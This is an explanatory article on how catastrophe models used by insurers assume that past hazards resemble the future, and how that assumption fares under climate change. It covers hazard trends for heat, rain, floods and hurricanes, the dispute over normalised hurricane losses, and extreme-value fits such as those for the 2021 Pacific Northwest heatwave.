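# Stationarity assumptions in catastrophe models under climate change, and learned models trained on past hazards

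## What is a catastrophe model, and where does it assume the past resembles the future?

A catastrophe model is software that combines simulated hazard events, property data and damage functions to estimate the distribution of losses from disasters such as hurricanes, floods, wildfires and earthquakes. Insurers use these models to set premiums, decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and judge how much capital they need to survive a year of heavy losses. Rating agencies and regulators use the same output. The best-known vendors, AIR, RMS and EQECAT, started between 1987 and 1994. Their hurricane models now carry the names Verisk, Moody's and Cotality, respectively.

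Much of the input to catastrophe models comes from weather records and old insurance claims, and the climate has changed since those were collected. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. It affects learned models, whose predictions are based on patterns in data instead of physical equations. They are now used to forecast weather, imitate climate models and predict floods. How much the two problems overlap depends on which parts of a catastrophe model come from the past, and in what form.

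### The four parts

Dlugolecki (2009), in *Coping with Climate Change*, lists four parts that most models share: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and financial terms.

The hazard part contains the event catalogue, a list of simulated storms or floods with an annual rate for each. The software also calculates a footprint for each event, which gives the strongest gust or greatest water depth at each point on a grid. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, a guide from a company that promotes open access to catastrophe modelling, mentions 10,000 simulated years as a common catalogue size. Each one is a possible version of a year under current conditions, not a reconstruction of a past year.

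Exposure is the insurer's list of buildings, with their location, construction, age, height and replacement cost. Vulnerability consists of damage functions, curves that convert the gust or water depth at a building into a mean damage ratio, the expected share of its value lost. Modellers put a spread around that mean because similar houses on the same street can suffer very different damage in the same storm. The financial part applies deductibles, limits and reinsurance. For a house worth 400,000 dollars and a gust that gives a mean damage ratio of 10 per cent, damage equal to the mean would be 40,000 dollars, and a deductible of 8,000 would leave the insurer 32,000 to pay. The sum over all policies is the event's loss. Repeating the calculation for every event completes the catalogue, which then lists a rate and a loss for each event.

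### From the catalogue to a loss curve

Write $\lambda_i$ for the annual rate of event $i$ and $L_i$ for its loss. The average annual loss is

$$\text{AAL} = \sum_i \lambda_i L_i .$$

Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, obtain this formula by letting each event arrive as an independent Poisson process. In a Poisson process arrivals do not influence one another and the average rate stays constant. The average says nothing about how bad a bad year can be, so insurers also want the exceedance curve. To get it, add up the rates of all events that cost at least $x$:

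$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_{i:\,L_i \ge x} \lambda_i .$$

Under the Poisson assumption a year passes without any such event with probability $e^{-\Lambda(x)}$. The probability that the year's largest loss reaches $x$ is therefore

$$P(\text{largest loss} \ge x) = 1 - e^{-\Lambda(x)} .$$

The return period is one divided by this annual probability. A catalogue of only four events is enough to show the working.

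| Loss (billion dollars) | Annual rate | Rate × loss | Rate of this loss or more | Annual probability | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 16.1% | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.075 | 7.2% | 13.8 |
| 15 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 2.5% | 40.5 |
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 200.5 |

The third column adds up to an average annual loss of 0.8 billion dollars. A loss of 15 billion dollars or more has a return period of about 40 years, meaning that it happens about once every 40 years on average. At constant rates, the chance of at least one such loss in any given 40 years is 63 per cent.

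The Poisson formula is a convention, and replacing it makes little difference in this example. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) calls it a common assumption and also works through an alternative in which each event happens at most once a year. Multiplying the probabilities that the two largest events do not occur gives a return period of 40.2 years instead of 40.5. Choosing between the largest loss in a year and the total loss can matter more. In an example from Homer and Li, a simulated year with losses of 500 and 300 counts as 500 on the largest-loss curve and 800 on the total-loss curve. In the catalogue above, two or more events fall in the same year only 1.4 per cent of the time, so its two curves nearly coincide. European windstorms, however, can cluster. Lothar and Martin struck much the same part of the continent within 36 hours of each other in 1999. Such clusters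 violate the Poisson assumption that events are independent, even if the average rate never changes.

### Why insurers do not price from claims alone

A motor insurer can set next year's premium from last year's claims because it sees thousands of accidents a year. Catastrophes are too rare for this method, as the four-event catalogue shows. If each event always costs the stated amount, the standard deviation of the annual loss is $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i L_i^2}$, or about 3.7 billion dollars, more than four times the average. Even the average of 30 years of claims has a standard error of about 0.67 billion, compared with a true average of 0.8 billion. In 47 per cent of 30-year periods, neither of the two large events occurs. An insurer with such a record would estimate the average annual loss at about 0.3 billion, and nothing in its claims would show that this was too low.

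*Catastrophe Modelling and Climate Change* (Toumi and Restell, 2014), a report for the Lloyd's insurance market, describes how underwriters before the 1990s relied on rules of thumb and imagined scenarios that addressed the severity of disasters but not their frequency. Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. During the storm, the modelling firm AIR faxed its clients a loss estimate of more than $13 billion. Months later, the industry put the total at $15.5 billion, and 11 insurers became insolvent. The use of catastrophe models grew rapidly after that.

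Old claims also come from towns that have since changed. Dlugolecki reproduces an AIR calculation of what past hurricanes would have cost with the buildings and property values of 2005. The Miami hurricane of 1926 ranks highest at 80 billion dollars, and Andrew would have cost 42 billion. Growth in property explains much of the rise in losses, so a trend in raw claims is poor evidence of a trend in storms. A catastrophe model separates exposure from hazard, which lets an insurer estimate what past storms would do to today's buildings, but this doesn't account for changes in the storms themselves.

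### Where stationarity comes in

Stationarity is the assumption that the probability distribution of a hazard does not change over time. A river's highest flow differs from one year to the next, but under stationarity each year's peak is a draw from the same distribution. Seasons are no objection, so long as every January has the same distribution as every other January. The attraction is practical. If all years are draws from one distribution, a modeller can estimate that distribution from the instrument record, and every extra year of data improves the estimate. Without stationarity an extra year from 1910 may make the estimate worse. (Whether climate change has killed the assumption or only demoted it is in dispute, as the title of the *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* indicates.)

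Clark (2022), who founded AIR, writes in *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* that the industry's models extrapolate from historical data on the assumption that history is a good guide. According to Clark, hurricane models use data going back to 1900, and relying on history this way was reasonable until recently. The models make this assumption in four places.

Catastrophe models most plainly assume that the past resembles the future in their event rates. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology reviews the hurricane models that insurers use in residential rate filings. Its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains a reference set of hurricanes from 1900 to 2024, three of which reached Florida at Category 5, the top of the scale. Three storms in 125 years give a rate of 0.024 a year, a calculation that weights 1900 the same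 as 2024. Even if the true rate had stayed constant, three events would give only an imprecise estimate, with a standard 95 per cent interval from about 0.005 to 0.07, or from one such landfall in 200 years to one in 14. Modellers therefore want long records. But if the rate has changed steadily, an average over the whole period estimates the rate in 1962, its midpoint. A shorter, more recent record gives a more current estimate but a noisier one.

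The Commission lets modellers start from a climate-adjusted set of storms instead of the raw counts if they can justify the adjustment. They must then report the modelled rates in a form that can be compared with the reference set.

The historical record may reveal little about whether the hurricane rate is changing. Earlier researchers assumed stationarity and estimated 5.45 hurricanes a year, landfalling or not, for 1965 to 1994. *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021) instead fits a rate that rises over time, and that rate also averages 5.45 over the same 30 years. The two models therefore have the same historical average but give different rates for next year. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* (2026) ties the rate to temperature using a Cox process, which is a Poisson process whose rate is itself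 random. One parameter sets the baseline rate and a second, $\beta$, sets how strongly the rate responds to a climate index. When $\beta$ is zero, the model produces an ordinary fixed-rate catalogue.

The second assumption that the past resembles the future concerns intensity. To simulate a hurricane, a modeller draws its central pressure, size and forward speed from probability distributions. The Florida Commission notes that many aspects of a hurricane model involve fitting such distributions to historical or climate-adjusted historical data. Oxenyuk, Gulati and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution Fits for Various Parameters in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, tested whether other distributions would fit the annual number of hurricanes, the radius of maximum winds and the shape of the pressure profile better than the current ones. Such tests are worthwhile, but a distribution that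 fits the same record better still relies on the assumption of stationarity.

Modellers also tune their simulated storms to real ones. Toumi and Restell include an account by EQECAT of its European windstorm model. The company took more than 50 years of wind measurements, fitted distributions to the severity, duration and track of historical storms, and perturbed those storms to produce a catalogue of about 20,000 events. It then checked storm frequency, clustering and geographical spread against a 1,200-year run of a global climate model. EQECAT left future climate scenarios out of its standard model, calling their inclusion premature, and pointed out that 50 years of data implicitly include any changes in climate over that period. They do, but a catalogue that pools all 50 years includes those changes only as an average, so it lags behind the present by about half the length of the record.

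The damage function is the last place where a catastrophe model assumes that the past resembles the future. Florida requires modellers to derive it from insurance claims combined with engineering analysis, supported by laboratory tests, field tests or site visits after storms. New claims can change it considerably. Guy Carpenter's *Model Change Management* (2024), a reinsurance broker's review of an update to the RMS hurricane model, reports that the previous version had underestimated damage to certain kinds of building, based on claims from Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022). Wind-driven rain had made losses worse, and cladding and windows had failed on mid-rise and high-rise blocks. The old damage curves may have been too low all along, so the update does not show that buildings had become weaker.

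### Physics, statistical fits and learned parts

Exposure and financial terms need no assumption about the climate, because the insurer can look up its present buildings and contracts. The rest of a model mixes physical simulation with statistical fits. The simulation represents how a windfield slows over rough ground, how surge moves inland and, in EQECAT's case, how storms form in a climate model. Friction works the same way in a warmer world, so these parts still apply if their inputs are up to date. Toumi and Restell observe that a surge simulation starting from today's mean sea level already includes past sea-level rise, with no refitting. However, modellers usually calibrate the constants in these simulations against observed storms. Event rates and storm parameters are statistical fits, and damage functions combine statistical fits with engineering knowledge.

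*Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025) says that catastrophe models can usually capture environmental processes that climate change affects, unlike simpler financial models that hold the loss distribution fixed. This ability comes from the physical parts of catastrophe models. An event catalogue with fixed rates has the same weakness as the simpler models, because it holds the frequency of events fixed instead of the loss distribution.

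There is little public evidence about the machine-learned parts of catastrophe models. In October 2025 the Florida Commission adopted its first standard on artificial intelligence, which requires vendors to document where they use it in the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial components, and how they collect data, train the models and measure their effectiveness. The standard does not establish which components of any vendor's model are learned. Some developers also use learned models to generate whole event catalogues. There is also no sharp boundary between learned and conventional components. A three-parameter damage curve fitted to claims is smaller and less flexible than a neural network fitted to the same claims, but both derive their behaviour from past data.

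### The same problem in the terms of machine learning

Let $x$ stand for the inputs to a predictor and $y$ for the outcome. For a damage function, $x$ is the gust at a building together with the building's characteristics, and $y$ is the damage. The training data have a joint distribution, which splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) .$$

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, the first factor, while the relation of outcome to input stays the same. For example, hurricanes may become more frequent while a gust of a given strength still does the same damage. Concept shift is a change in the second factor, the relation itself, so that the same wind on what the model records as the same building produces a different loss. Ageing roofs could cause this if the model leaves out roof age, and so could changes in litigation. The Florida Commission reviews how modellers account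 for the legal environment and for public adjusters, who negotiate claims on behalf of policyholders, because both affect what an insurer pays for a given amount of damage.

Suppose the rate of the 15-billion-dollar event in the four-event catalogue rises from 0.02 to 0.03 a year. The average annual loss rises from 0.8 to 0.95 billion, and the return period of a loss of 15 billion or more drops from about 40 years to 29. The 200-year loss stays at 40 billion. Now suppose instead that the rates stay the same and every event does 20 per cent more damage. The average annual loss is almost the same, at 0.96 billion, but the 40-year loss rises from 15 to 18 billion and the 200-year loss from 40 to 48 billion. An insurer that watches only the average cannot tell which change has happened, and raising the event rates in its model will not correct a damage function that understates losses.

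Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the model takes as input. For a model that predicts the number of hurricanes from sea-surface temperature, warmer water is covariate shift, and a new relation between temperature and hurricanes is concept shift. *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* acknowledges that the relations it uses between weather variables and insurance losses may also change, especially if the climate passes a tipping point.

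Both kinds of shift can occur within the range of conditions that the data cover. The support of a distribution is the range of conditions to which it gives any probability, and prediction outside the support of the training data is extrapolation. Florida's reference set has six Category 4 landfalls in the south-west of the state and none at Category 5. These counts alone would put the rate of Category 5 landfalls there at zero, which no modeller accepts. One purpose of fitting smooth distributions and simulating thousands of storms is to extend the support past the worst event on record. The simulated events beyond that point depend on the shape of the curve the modeller chose and on whatever physics limits the storm. Claims and measurements can't be used to check them, because such data exist only at shorter return periods. Oasis LMF advises that users must rely on expert judgement at longer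 ones.

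## Which hazards have already changed, and can the records show it?

An event catalogue fitted to old records goes out of date only if the hazard has changed since. Measurements clearly show such a change for heat, heavy rain and sea level, but a change is harder to detect for hurricanes. Hurricanes that hit the mainland United States account for more than two-thirds of the world's catastrophe losses since 1980, according to Munich Re data that Weinkle and colleagues (2018) cite. Physics gives good reason to expect stronger storms in a warmer climate, but the US landfall record has no significant trend.

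### Heat, heavy rain and the sea

Worldwide, the hottest day of the year warmed by 0.19 °C per decade between 1966 and 2015, or almost 1 °C in total. *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a review of several hundred papers, also gives a rate of 0.25 °C per decade from 1986 onwards, faster than the rise in the annual mean. Heat is the easiest hazard to track because every weather station records a hottest day every year.

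Air can hold about 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming, so the heaviest rain should become heavier. Slater and colleagues report that it has become heavier at about two-thirds of stations worldwide, whereas roughly half would show an increase by chance if nothing had changed. The evidence is strong for all stations together but much weaker for any one of them. Counting the days above a high threshold makes change easier to detect, because it uses more of the data than the single wettest day of each year. The number of extreme rain days has risen more clearly than the amount of rain that falls.

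On coasts, the main change so far is a rise in mean sea level. *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* (Faulkner, Luxford and Sharkey, 2020), a review for the Environment Agency in England that narrowed 9,749 articles down to 144, concludes that mean sea level is rising but that storm surge, the extra height added by wind and low pressure, can be treated as stationary even over a century. But a higher mean sea level raises the water level reached during every surge. Suppose the annual rate of exceeding a level $z$ falls off as $e^{-(z-\mu)/\sigma}$, a common approximation for high water levels, where $\mu$ rises with mean sea level and $\sigma$ is 10 cm. A 10 cm rise in mean sea level then multiplies the rate by $e$, or about 2.7, so the old 100-year level is exceeded every 37 years on average.

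### Why heavier rain has not meant bigger river floods

River floods have not increased along with rainfall. *If Precipitation Extremes Are Increasing, Why Aren't Floods?* (Sharma, Wasko and Lettenmaier, 2018) lists many studies that found little or no increase in flood size, including some that found more decreases than increases. Soil moisture is part of the explanation. In US data that the paper reproduces, only 36 per cent of extreme rainfalls (the top 1 per cent) led to an extreme river flow. The figure was 62 per cent when the soil was wetter than the median and 13 per cent when it was drier.

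Those percentages imply that about 47 per cent of the extreme rainfalls landed on wet soil. If warming cut that share to 40 per cent, the proportion of extreme rainfalls that caused floods would drop from 36 to about 33 per cent. Extreme rainfalls would then have to become 10 per cent more frequent to keep the number of floods the same.

Sharma and colleagues suggest other causes too. Storms may be covering less ground, which matters most in large catchments, and there is less snow to melt. Cities are an exception because paved ground stores little water. An earlier study of more than 14,000 US catchments found a significant increase in floods in about 10 per cent of them, mostly urban ones. The rarest floods may also be an exception, since a big enough storm saturates the soil however dry it was. Sharma and colleagues therefore expect the rarest floods to grow while common ones shrink.

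Drier soil causes concept shift in a model that predicts river flow from rainfall alone, because the same rain now produces less flow. Updating only the model's rainfall input could therefore make its predictions worse.

*Global changes in 20‐year, 50‐year, and 100‐year river floods* (2021), also led by Slater, fits distributions that change over time to the highest daily flow of each year. The 20-year and 50-year floods mostly increased in temperate zones and decreased in arid, tropical, polar and cold ones. The 100-year floods mostly decreased in arid and temperate zones, with mixed trends in cold ones. The temperate pattern is the reverse of what Sharma and colleagues expect, but few stations have records long enough to judge. A river has a 40 per cent chance of reaching its 100-year level at least once in 50 years, so the estimated trend in that level depends heavily on the shape of the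 fitted distribution.

Faulkner and colleagues found a general, though not universal, consensus that both rainfall and flood flows are increasing in Britain. Some of the studies that disagree use historical evidence going back several centuries. Wet and dry years come in clusters, and Faulkner and colleagues warn that a real change could stay undetectable for decades at some sites.

### Wildfire weather and hail

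Fire weather combines heat, dryness and wind, so its trend is only as clear as theirs. Heat has clearly increased. Slater and colleagues report that researchers have detected drought trends in many places, but droughts are few and their start and end are hard to determine. Trends in strong wind are even less certain and differ widely between reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining observations with a physical model. The area burned is a poor substitute for a weather record because it also depends on ignitions, firefighting and forest management.

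For hail, even the expected direction of change is unclear. Moister air can feed stronger updraughts, which grow larger stones, but a deeper layer of warm air melts more of each stone as it falls. Ground records depend on someone being there to report the hail, and both the weather and the number of people have changed. US insured losses from tornadoes, hail, straight-line winds and severe thunderstorms were $51 billion in 2025, the third year in a row above $50 billion (Rodriguez, 2026, *Severe storm losses stay above $50 billion for third year*). That total does not separate hail from the other hazards, and the Insurance Information Institute, which compiled it, attributes only part of the rise in losses to weather.

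### Why hurricane trends are hard to detect

A hurricane is a heat engine powered by warm seawater, so a warmer sea raises its maximum possible strength. Most storms fall short of that limit because wind shear disrupts them, they stir up cold water, or they reach land too soon. *Attribution of 2020 hurricane season extreme rainfall to human-induced climate change* says this makes the effect of warmer seas on hurricanes hard to quantify, but cites a recent expert assessment suggesting that storms have become more intense.

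Klotzbach and colleagues (2018) found no significant trend since 1900 in the frequency or intensity of hurricanes at US landfall. Globally, where there are more events to count, *More tropical cyclones are striking coasts with major intensities at landfall* reports a significant increase in such landfalls. Its reanalysis of earlier counts gives a doubling time of 48 years for 1970–2010 but 70 years for 1970–2017. Seven more years of data cut the estimated growth from 1.4 to 1.0 per cent a year. No single ocean basin shows a significant trend for 1970–2020.

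The small number of events explains much of this. Weinkle and colleagues count 206 US hurricane landfalls from 1900 to 2017. About a third of these, some 68, were major hurricanes (Category 3 or above), which caused more than 80 per cent of the damage. For $N$ events spread evenly over $T$ years, the standard error of a fitted growth rate is about $\sqrt{12/N}/T$, or 0.36 per cent a year for major landfalls. Even if their rate had grown by 0.7 per cent a year, and so more than doubled over the record, the trend would have had only a 50 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent significance test, so the absence of a significant trend does not rule out a large increase.

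A slow cycle in the Atlantic also makes hurricane trends harder to interpret. Willoughby, Hernandez and Pinnock (2024), in *Trends in U.S. Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Damage, 1900–2022*, describe warm phases with more major hurricanes from the mid-1920s to the early 1960s and since 1995, with a cool, quiet phase between them. A record that starts in the quiet phase will slope upwards whether or not greenhouse gases are responsible. AEI's *U.S. Hurricane Overview 2024* makes this point about studies that begin in the 1970s. *Observed Changes in the Frequency, Intensity, and Spatial Patterns* reports significant changes in the frequency of US hurricanes and tropical storms between 2000 and 2019, but Slater and colleagues warn that even a 30-year shift can be temporary.

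Researchers also disagree about whether the cycle is natural. Some attribute most of it to aerosols, including air pollution. If they are right, an analyst who subtracts the cycle as natural variability also removes part of the human influence.

### Restating old losses at today's values

Damage records offer another way to look for a trend, once an analyst has removed the growth in property. Loss normalisation estimates what an old storm would cost if it struck today. Muller, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Hurricane Damage in the United States*, use

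$$D_{2022} = D_y \times I \times W \times P ,$$

where $D_y$ is the damage reported in year $y$, $I$ is the rise in prices since then, $W$ the rise in real wealth per person and $P$ the population growth in the counties that the storm hit. Hurricane Alicia did $3 billion of damage in Texas in 1983. Multiplying by 2.48 for prices, 2.07 for wealth and 1.87 for population gives $28.8 billion. A version that counts housing units instead of people gives nearly the same answer.

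Other choices in normalizing damage matter far more. The dataset that Willoughby and colleagues use puts the Galveston hurricane of 1900 at $172 billion, partly by scaling its damage with growth in Harris County, which contains Houston and has 64 times the population it had then. Muller and colleagues leave that county out and get $53 billion to $58 billion. Because the storm came at the start of the record, a high value for it flattens any upward trend. Muller and colleagues also rank Katrina (2005) above the Miami hurricane of 1926. A year later, Mooney, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Continental US Tropical Cyclone Damage Estimates From 1900–2023*, refined how they weight the affected counties, which reversed the order. Martinez (2020), in *Improving Normalized Hurricane Damages*, objects to the price index and prefers building costs, which raise the estimated chance of extremely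 damaging seasons.

The formula also assumes that a house today is as easy to damage as one in 1926. Florida's building codes have made houses harder to damage, so normalised losses for old storms are probably too high, which could hide a rise in the hazard. More complete accounting of recent damage has the opposite effect. Estimates before 1980 drew on a shifting mix of Red Cross, insurance and press figures, while later ones include federal flood insurance claims. Muller and colleagues decline to fit a trend because of this inconsistency.

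### The dispute over what remains

Weinkle and colleagues tested for a trend in normalised hurricane damage between 1900 and 2017, which totalled about $2 trillion, and found no significant one. As a check, they compared the damage with the landfall record, which also has no significant trend, and concluded that biases in the method are absent or cancel out. This check is weak because a large change could go undetected in the landfall record.

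Aslak Grinsted's team at the University of Copenhagen converted each hurricane's losses into the area of total destruction that would have caused them. By that measure, the most destructive hurricanes are three times as frequent as they were a century ago, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hurricanes that cause major destruction are becoming more frequent, study says* (2019).

Willoughby and colleagues also found an increase in normalised losses. A line fitted to the losses of individual storms falls by about 1 per cent a year, which they attribute to small storms that went unrecorded before 1940. They therefore added up the losses in five-year blocks, and these totals grow by 1.06 per cent a year, or 3.6-fold since 1900. Randomly shuffling the blocks produces a rise that steep 5.9 per cent of the time. Ten of the 20 costliest storms have struck since 2000, a period that covers 19 per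 cent of the years studied. If these storms were equally likely to strike in any year, the probability of such a cluster would be 0.002.

That calculation mixes warm and cool Atlantic phases. In the warm phases alone, eight of the costliest storms struck in 44 years of the twentieth century and ten struck in the 23 years from 2000. If those 18 storms had been spread at random over the 67 years, ten or more would have struck in the later period about 5 per cent of the time, which is suggestive but much weaker evidence than the earlier figure of 0.002.

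Roger Pielke Jr., a co-author of the Weinkle study, attacks the loss database that both Grinsted's team and Willoughby's used, which came from an online tool run by the insurer ICAT. In *We Found an Excel File Online* (2024), from his newsletter The Honest Broker, Pielke calls the dataset "fake" and says that somebody spliced two incompatible series together at 1980. Its totals are 112 per cent of the official figures before that year and 141 per cent afterwards. He repeats the case in *Do Not Use the ICAT Hurricane Loss "Dataset"*, and in *A THB Follow Up* he describes asking the journal to retract Grinsted's paper. The journal refused after a reviewer judged that the conclusions held up with other datasets, which Pielke says are subsets of the disputed one.

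The splice seems to explain only part of the trend, though Pielke says it explains all of it. Going by his percentages, a jump of that size in 1980 would add only about a quarter of a percentage point a year to a line fitted from 1900 to 2022. Willoughby and colleagues reran their analysis on the Weinkle data and still found growth of 0.66 per cent a year, though with a p-value of 0.23 it could easily be chance. Their *Reply to Pielke (2025)* adds that the costliest storms become significantly more frequent in that dataset too. They also criticise the dataset for putting Katrina's original damage at $82 billion, against the National Hurricane Center's $125 billion, and for assigning typical losses to nearly 40 storms with no recorded damage. The assigned losses total only about $33 billion, too little to matter much.

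The two results are closer than the argument suggests. The p-value for the 1.06 per cent estimate implies a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 2.2 per cent a year. An interval of the same width around the 0.66 per cent estimate runs from about −0.4 to 1.8 per cent. Both datasets are therefore compatible with anything from no trend to a large one, and even a firm trend would not identify its cause. Weinkle and colleagues advise against using normalised losses to look for climate trends, because climate data are better for that purpose.

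| Peril | Physical expectation | Observed trend | Main limit of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Strong | Strong: hottest day up 0.19 °C per decade, 1966–2015 | Few for this purpose |
| Heavy rain | Strong | Strong worldwide, weak at single stations | Noise at any one site |
| Coastal flooding | Strong, through sea level | Strong for mean sea level, none established for UK surge | Few extreme surges at any one site |
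| River floods | Mixed: rarest up, common ones down | Mixed, varying with climate zone and rarity | Few stations with long records |
| Wildfire weather | Strong for heat, less certain for wind | Clear for heat, uncertain for the combination | Inconsistent wind data |
| Tropical cyclones | Strong for maximum intensity | Weak: major landfalls up worldwide since 1970, no significant US trend since 1900 | Few landfalls and decades-long cycles |
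| Hail | Unclear | Not established | Reports depend on observers |

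## How wrong is a model that ignores a changing climate?

Ignoring climate change matters most for rare events, because a small shift in typical weather can greatly change how often extremes occur. But even a model that includes the shift can fail badly if it misjudges how severe extremes can get, as happened with the 2021 heatwave on the Pacific coast of North America.

### The generalised extreme value distribution

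To estimate how often rare weather occurs, researchers often take the largest value in each year, such as the rainfall on the wettest day, and fit a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to these annual maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many values approximately follows this distribution, whatever distribution the individual values come from. The probability that a year's maximum does not exceed $y$ is

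$$F(y) = \exp\left\{-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\},$$

for values of $y$ that make the square bracket positive. The location $\mu$ sets the general level of the annual maxima, and the scale $\sigma$ sets how much they vary from year to year. The shape $\xi$ controls how quickly very large values become improbable. As *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) explains, a negative shape gives the distribution an upper limit. With a shape of zero there is no limit, but the probability of ever larger values falls quickly. With a positive shape it falls much more slowly, and at 0.5 or above the variance is infinite.

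The distribution with a shape of zero is the Gumbel distribution. Its level with a return period of $T$ years is

$$y_T = \mu - \sigma \ln\left[-\ln\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)\right].$$

Suppose the wettest day of the year at some site follows a Gumbel distribution with a location of 100 mm and a scale of 20 mm. For $T = 100$ the outer logarithm is −4.60, so the 100-year rainfall is 100 + 20 × 4.60 = 192 mm. If the location then rises by 10 per cent to 110 mm, the annual probability of exceeding 192 mm rises from 1 to 1.64 per cent, a return period of 61 years. If the scale also rises by 10 per cent, the return period drops to 42 years.

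| Change in the distribution | Return period of 192 mm (years) | Return period of 238 mm (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 |
| Location up 10% | 61 | 607 |
| Scale up 10% | 66 | 534 |
| Both up 10% | 42 | 339 |
| Location up 10%, scale down 10% | 96 | 1,236 |

Raising the location by 10 mm, half of the scale, multiplies the annual rate of exceeding any rare level by about $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. A change in scale has more effect on rarer events, and the scale can rise or fall. *A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* (2026) finds that, for summer heat in one European region, the location rises with global temperature while the scale seems to fall. In the climate-model runs analysed in *Non-stationary time series attribution for heatwaves over Europe* (2026), the scale increases over time. In the last row of the table, a smaller scale almost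 cancels the effect of the higher location on the 100-year rainfall and makes the 1,000-year rainfall rarer than before.

### How far a long record lags behind

The lag of a long-run average, roughly half the length of the record, is easy to calculate exactly. The last $n$ years lie 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$ years before the coming one, so their average distance from it is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2}\ \text{years}.$$

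Under a linear trend of $b$ a year, the average of an $n$-year record is therefore off by $b(n+1)/2$. The average of the 125-year record from 1900 to 2024 lags 63 years behind 2025, while that of a 30-year record lags by 15.5 years. Each additional year of data lengthens the lag by six months.

With a lag of 63 years, a trend of only 1.6 mm per decade puts the location 10 mm too low, as in the rainfall example. A stationary fit offsets a little of this error because the trend raises its estimate of year-to-year variation. Matching a Gumbel distribution to the mean and variance of such a record would give a scale of 20.5 mm, instead of 20 mm, and a 100-year rainfall of 194 mm. The true return period of 194 mm in the coming year would be 67 years.

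The same lag affects event rates. *Pricing Excess-of-Loss Reinsurance and CAT Bonds under Climate Uncertainty* fits a warming trend of 0.00815 °C a year to global temperatures from 1880 to 2020, and assumes that warming at this pace raises the rate of catastrophes by about 0.5 per cent a year. If both figures are right, the average rate since 1900 is 25 per cent below the rate for the coming year, and a 30-year average is 7 per cent below it. Growth that slow would usually go undetected in the record of major US hurricane landfalls, so an insurer could underestimate the hurricane rate by a quarter without seeing a significant trend.

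### An event above the fitted limit

These errors change a return period by a factor of two or three. A much larger error is possible when the shape is negative, because the distribution then has an upper limit at

$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\xi},$$

which lies above the location since $\xi$ is below zero. Engineers may want such a limit for planning. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), which covers continental France, treats it as an indication of the worst heat that equipment could face. An event catalogue drawn from the distribution would contain nothing beyond the limit. If nature then exceeds it, the model has given a real event a probability of zero.

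In late June 2021, a heat wave hit the Pacific Northwest, the region around Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over the area and took the highest value of each year. The 2021 value was 39.7 °C, and the previous record was 34.0 °C. British Columbia alone had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths.

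Philip and colleagues used a nonstationary model, a GEV distribution whose location rose in proportion to global mean temperature, at about twice the rate, while its scale and shape stayed constant. Fitted to the years before 2021, the distribution described the data very well, but its upper limit was 35.5 ± 1.3 °C, and the heatwave exceeded that limit by 4.2 °C.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other fits. In one, they still left out the 2021 value but rejected any parameters that made it impossible. The shape parameter changed from about −0.4 to about −0.2, the fit to earlier years became noticeably worse, and the return period of the heatwave was still at least 10,000 years. The other fit included the 2021 value and gave a return period of about 1,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval starting at 100 years. They found none of the three fits fully satisfactory and used the last.

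The limit is so unstable because calculating it means dividing by the shape, a small number that is hard to estimate. With the last fit's scale of 1.7 °C, the limit is 4.25 °C above the location if the shape is −0.4 and 8.5 °C above it if the shape is −0.2. The 95 per cent interval for the shape runs from −0.5 to 0, so even with the heatwave included, the data are consistent with anything from a limit 3.4 °C above the location to no limit.

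### Whether the fit or the climate was at fault

Philip and colleagues offered two explanations for the heatwave. It may have been "really bad luck", a very improbable draw from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. Or feedbacks may have amplified it, in which case it came from a different distribution and heat extremes are growing faster than a steadily shifting GEV implies. They assumed the first explanation and left the second for further research.

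According to *Extremes on Rewind* (2026), the 2021 heatwave was caused by a strong ridge of high pressure that brought clear skies close to the summer solstice, sinking air that warmed as it was compressed, and winds that kept cool ocean air offshore. Earlier heatwaves had similar conditions, but several were exceptionally strong in 2021. This is consistent with an extreme draw from the old distribution, though it does not rule out feedbacks that strengthened those conditions.

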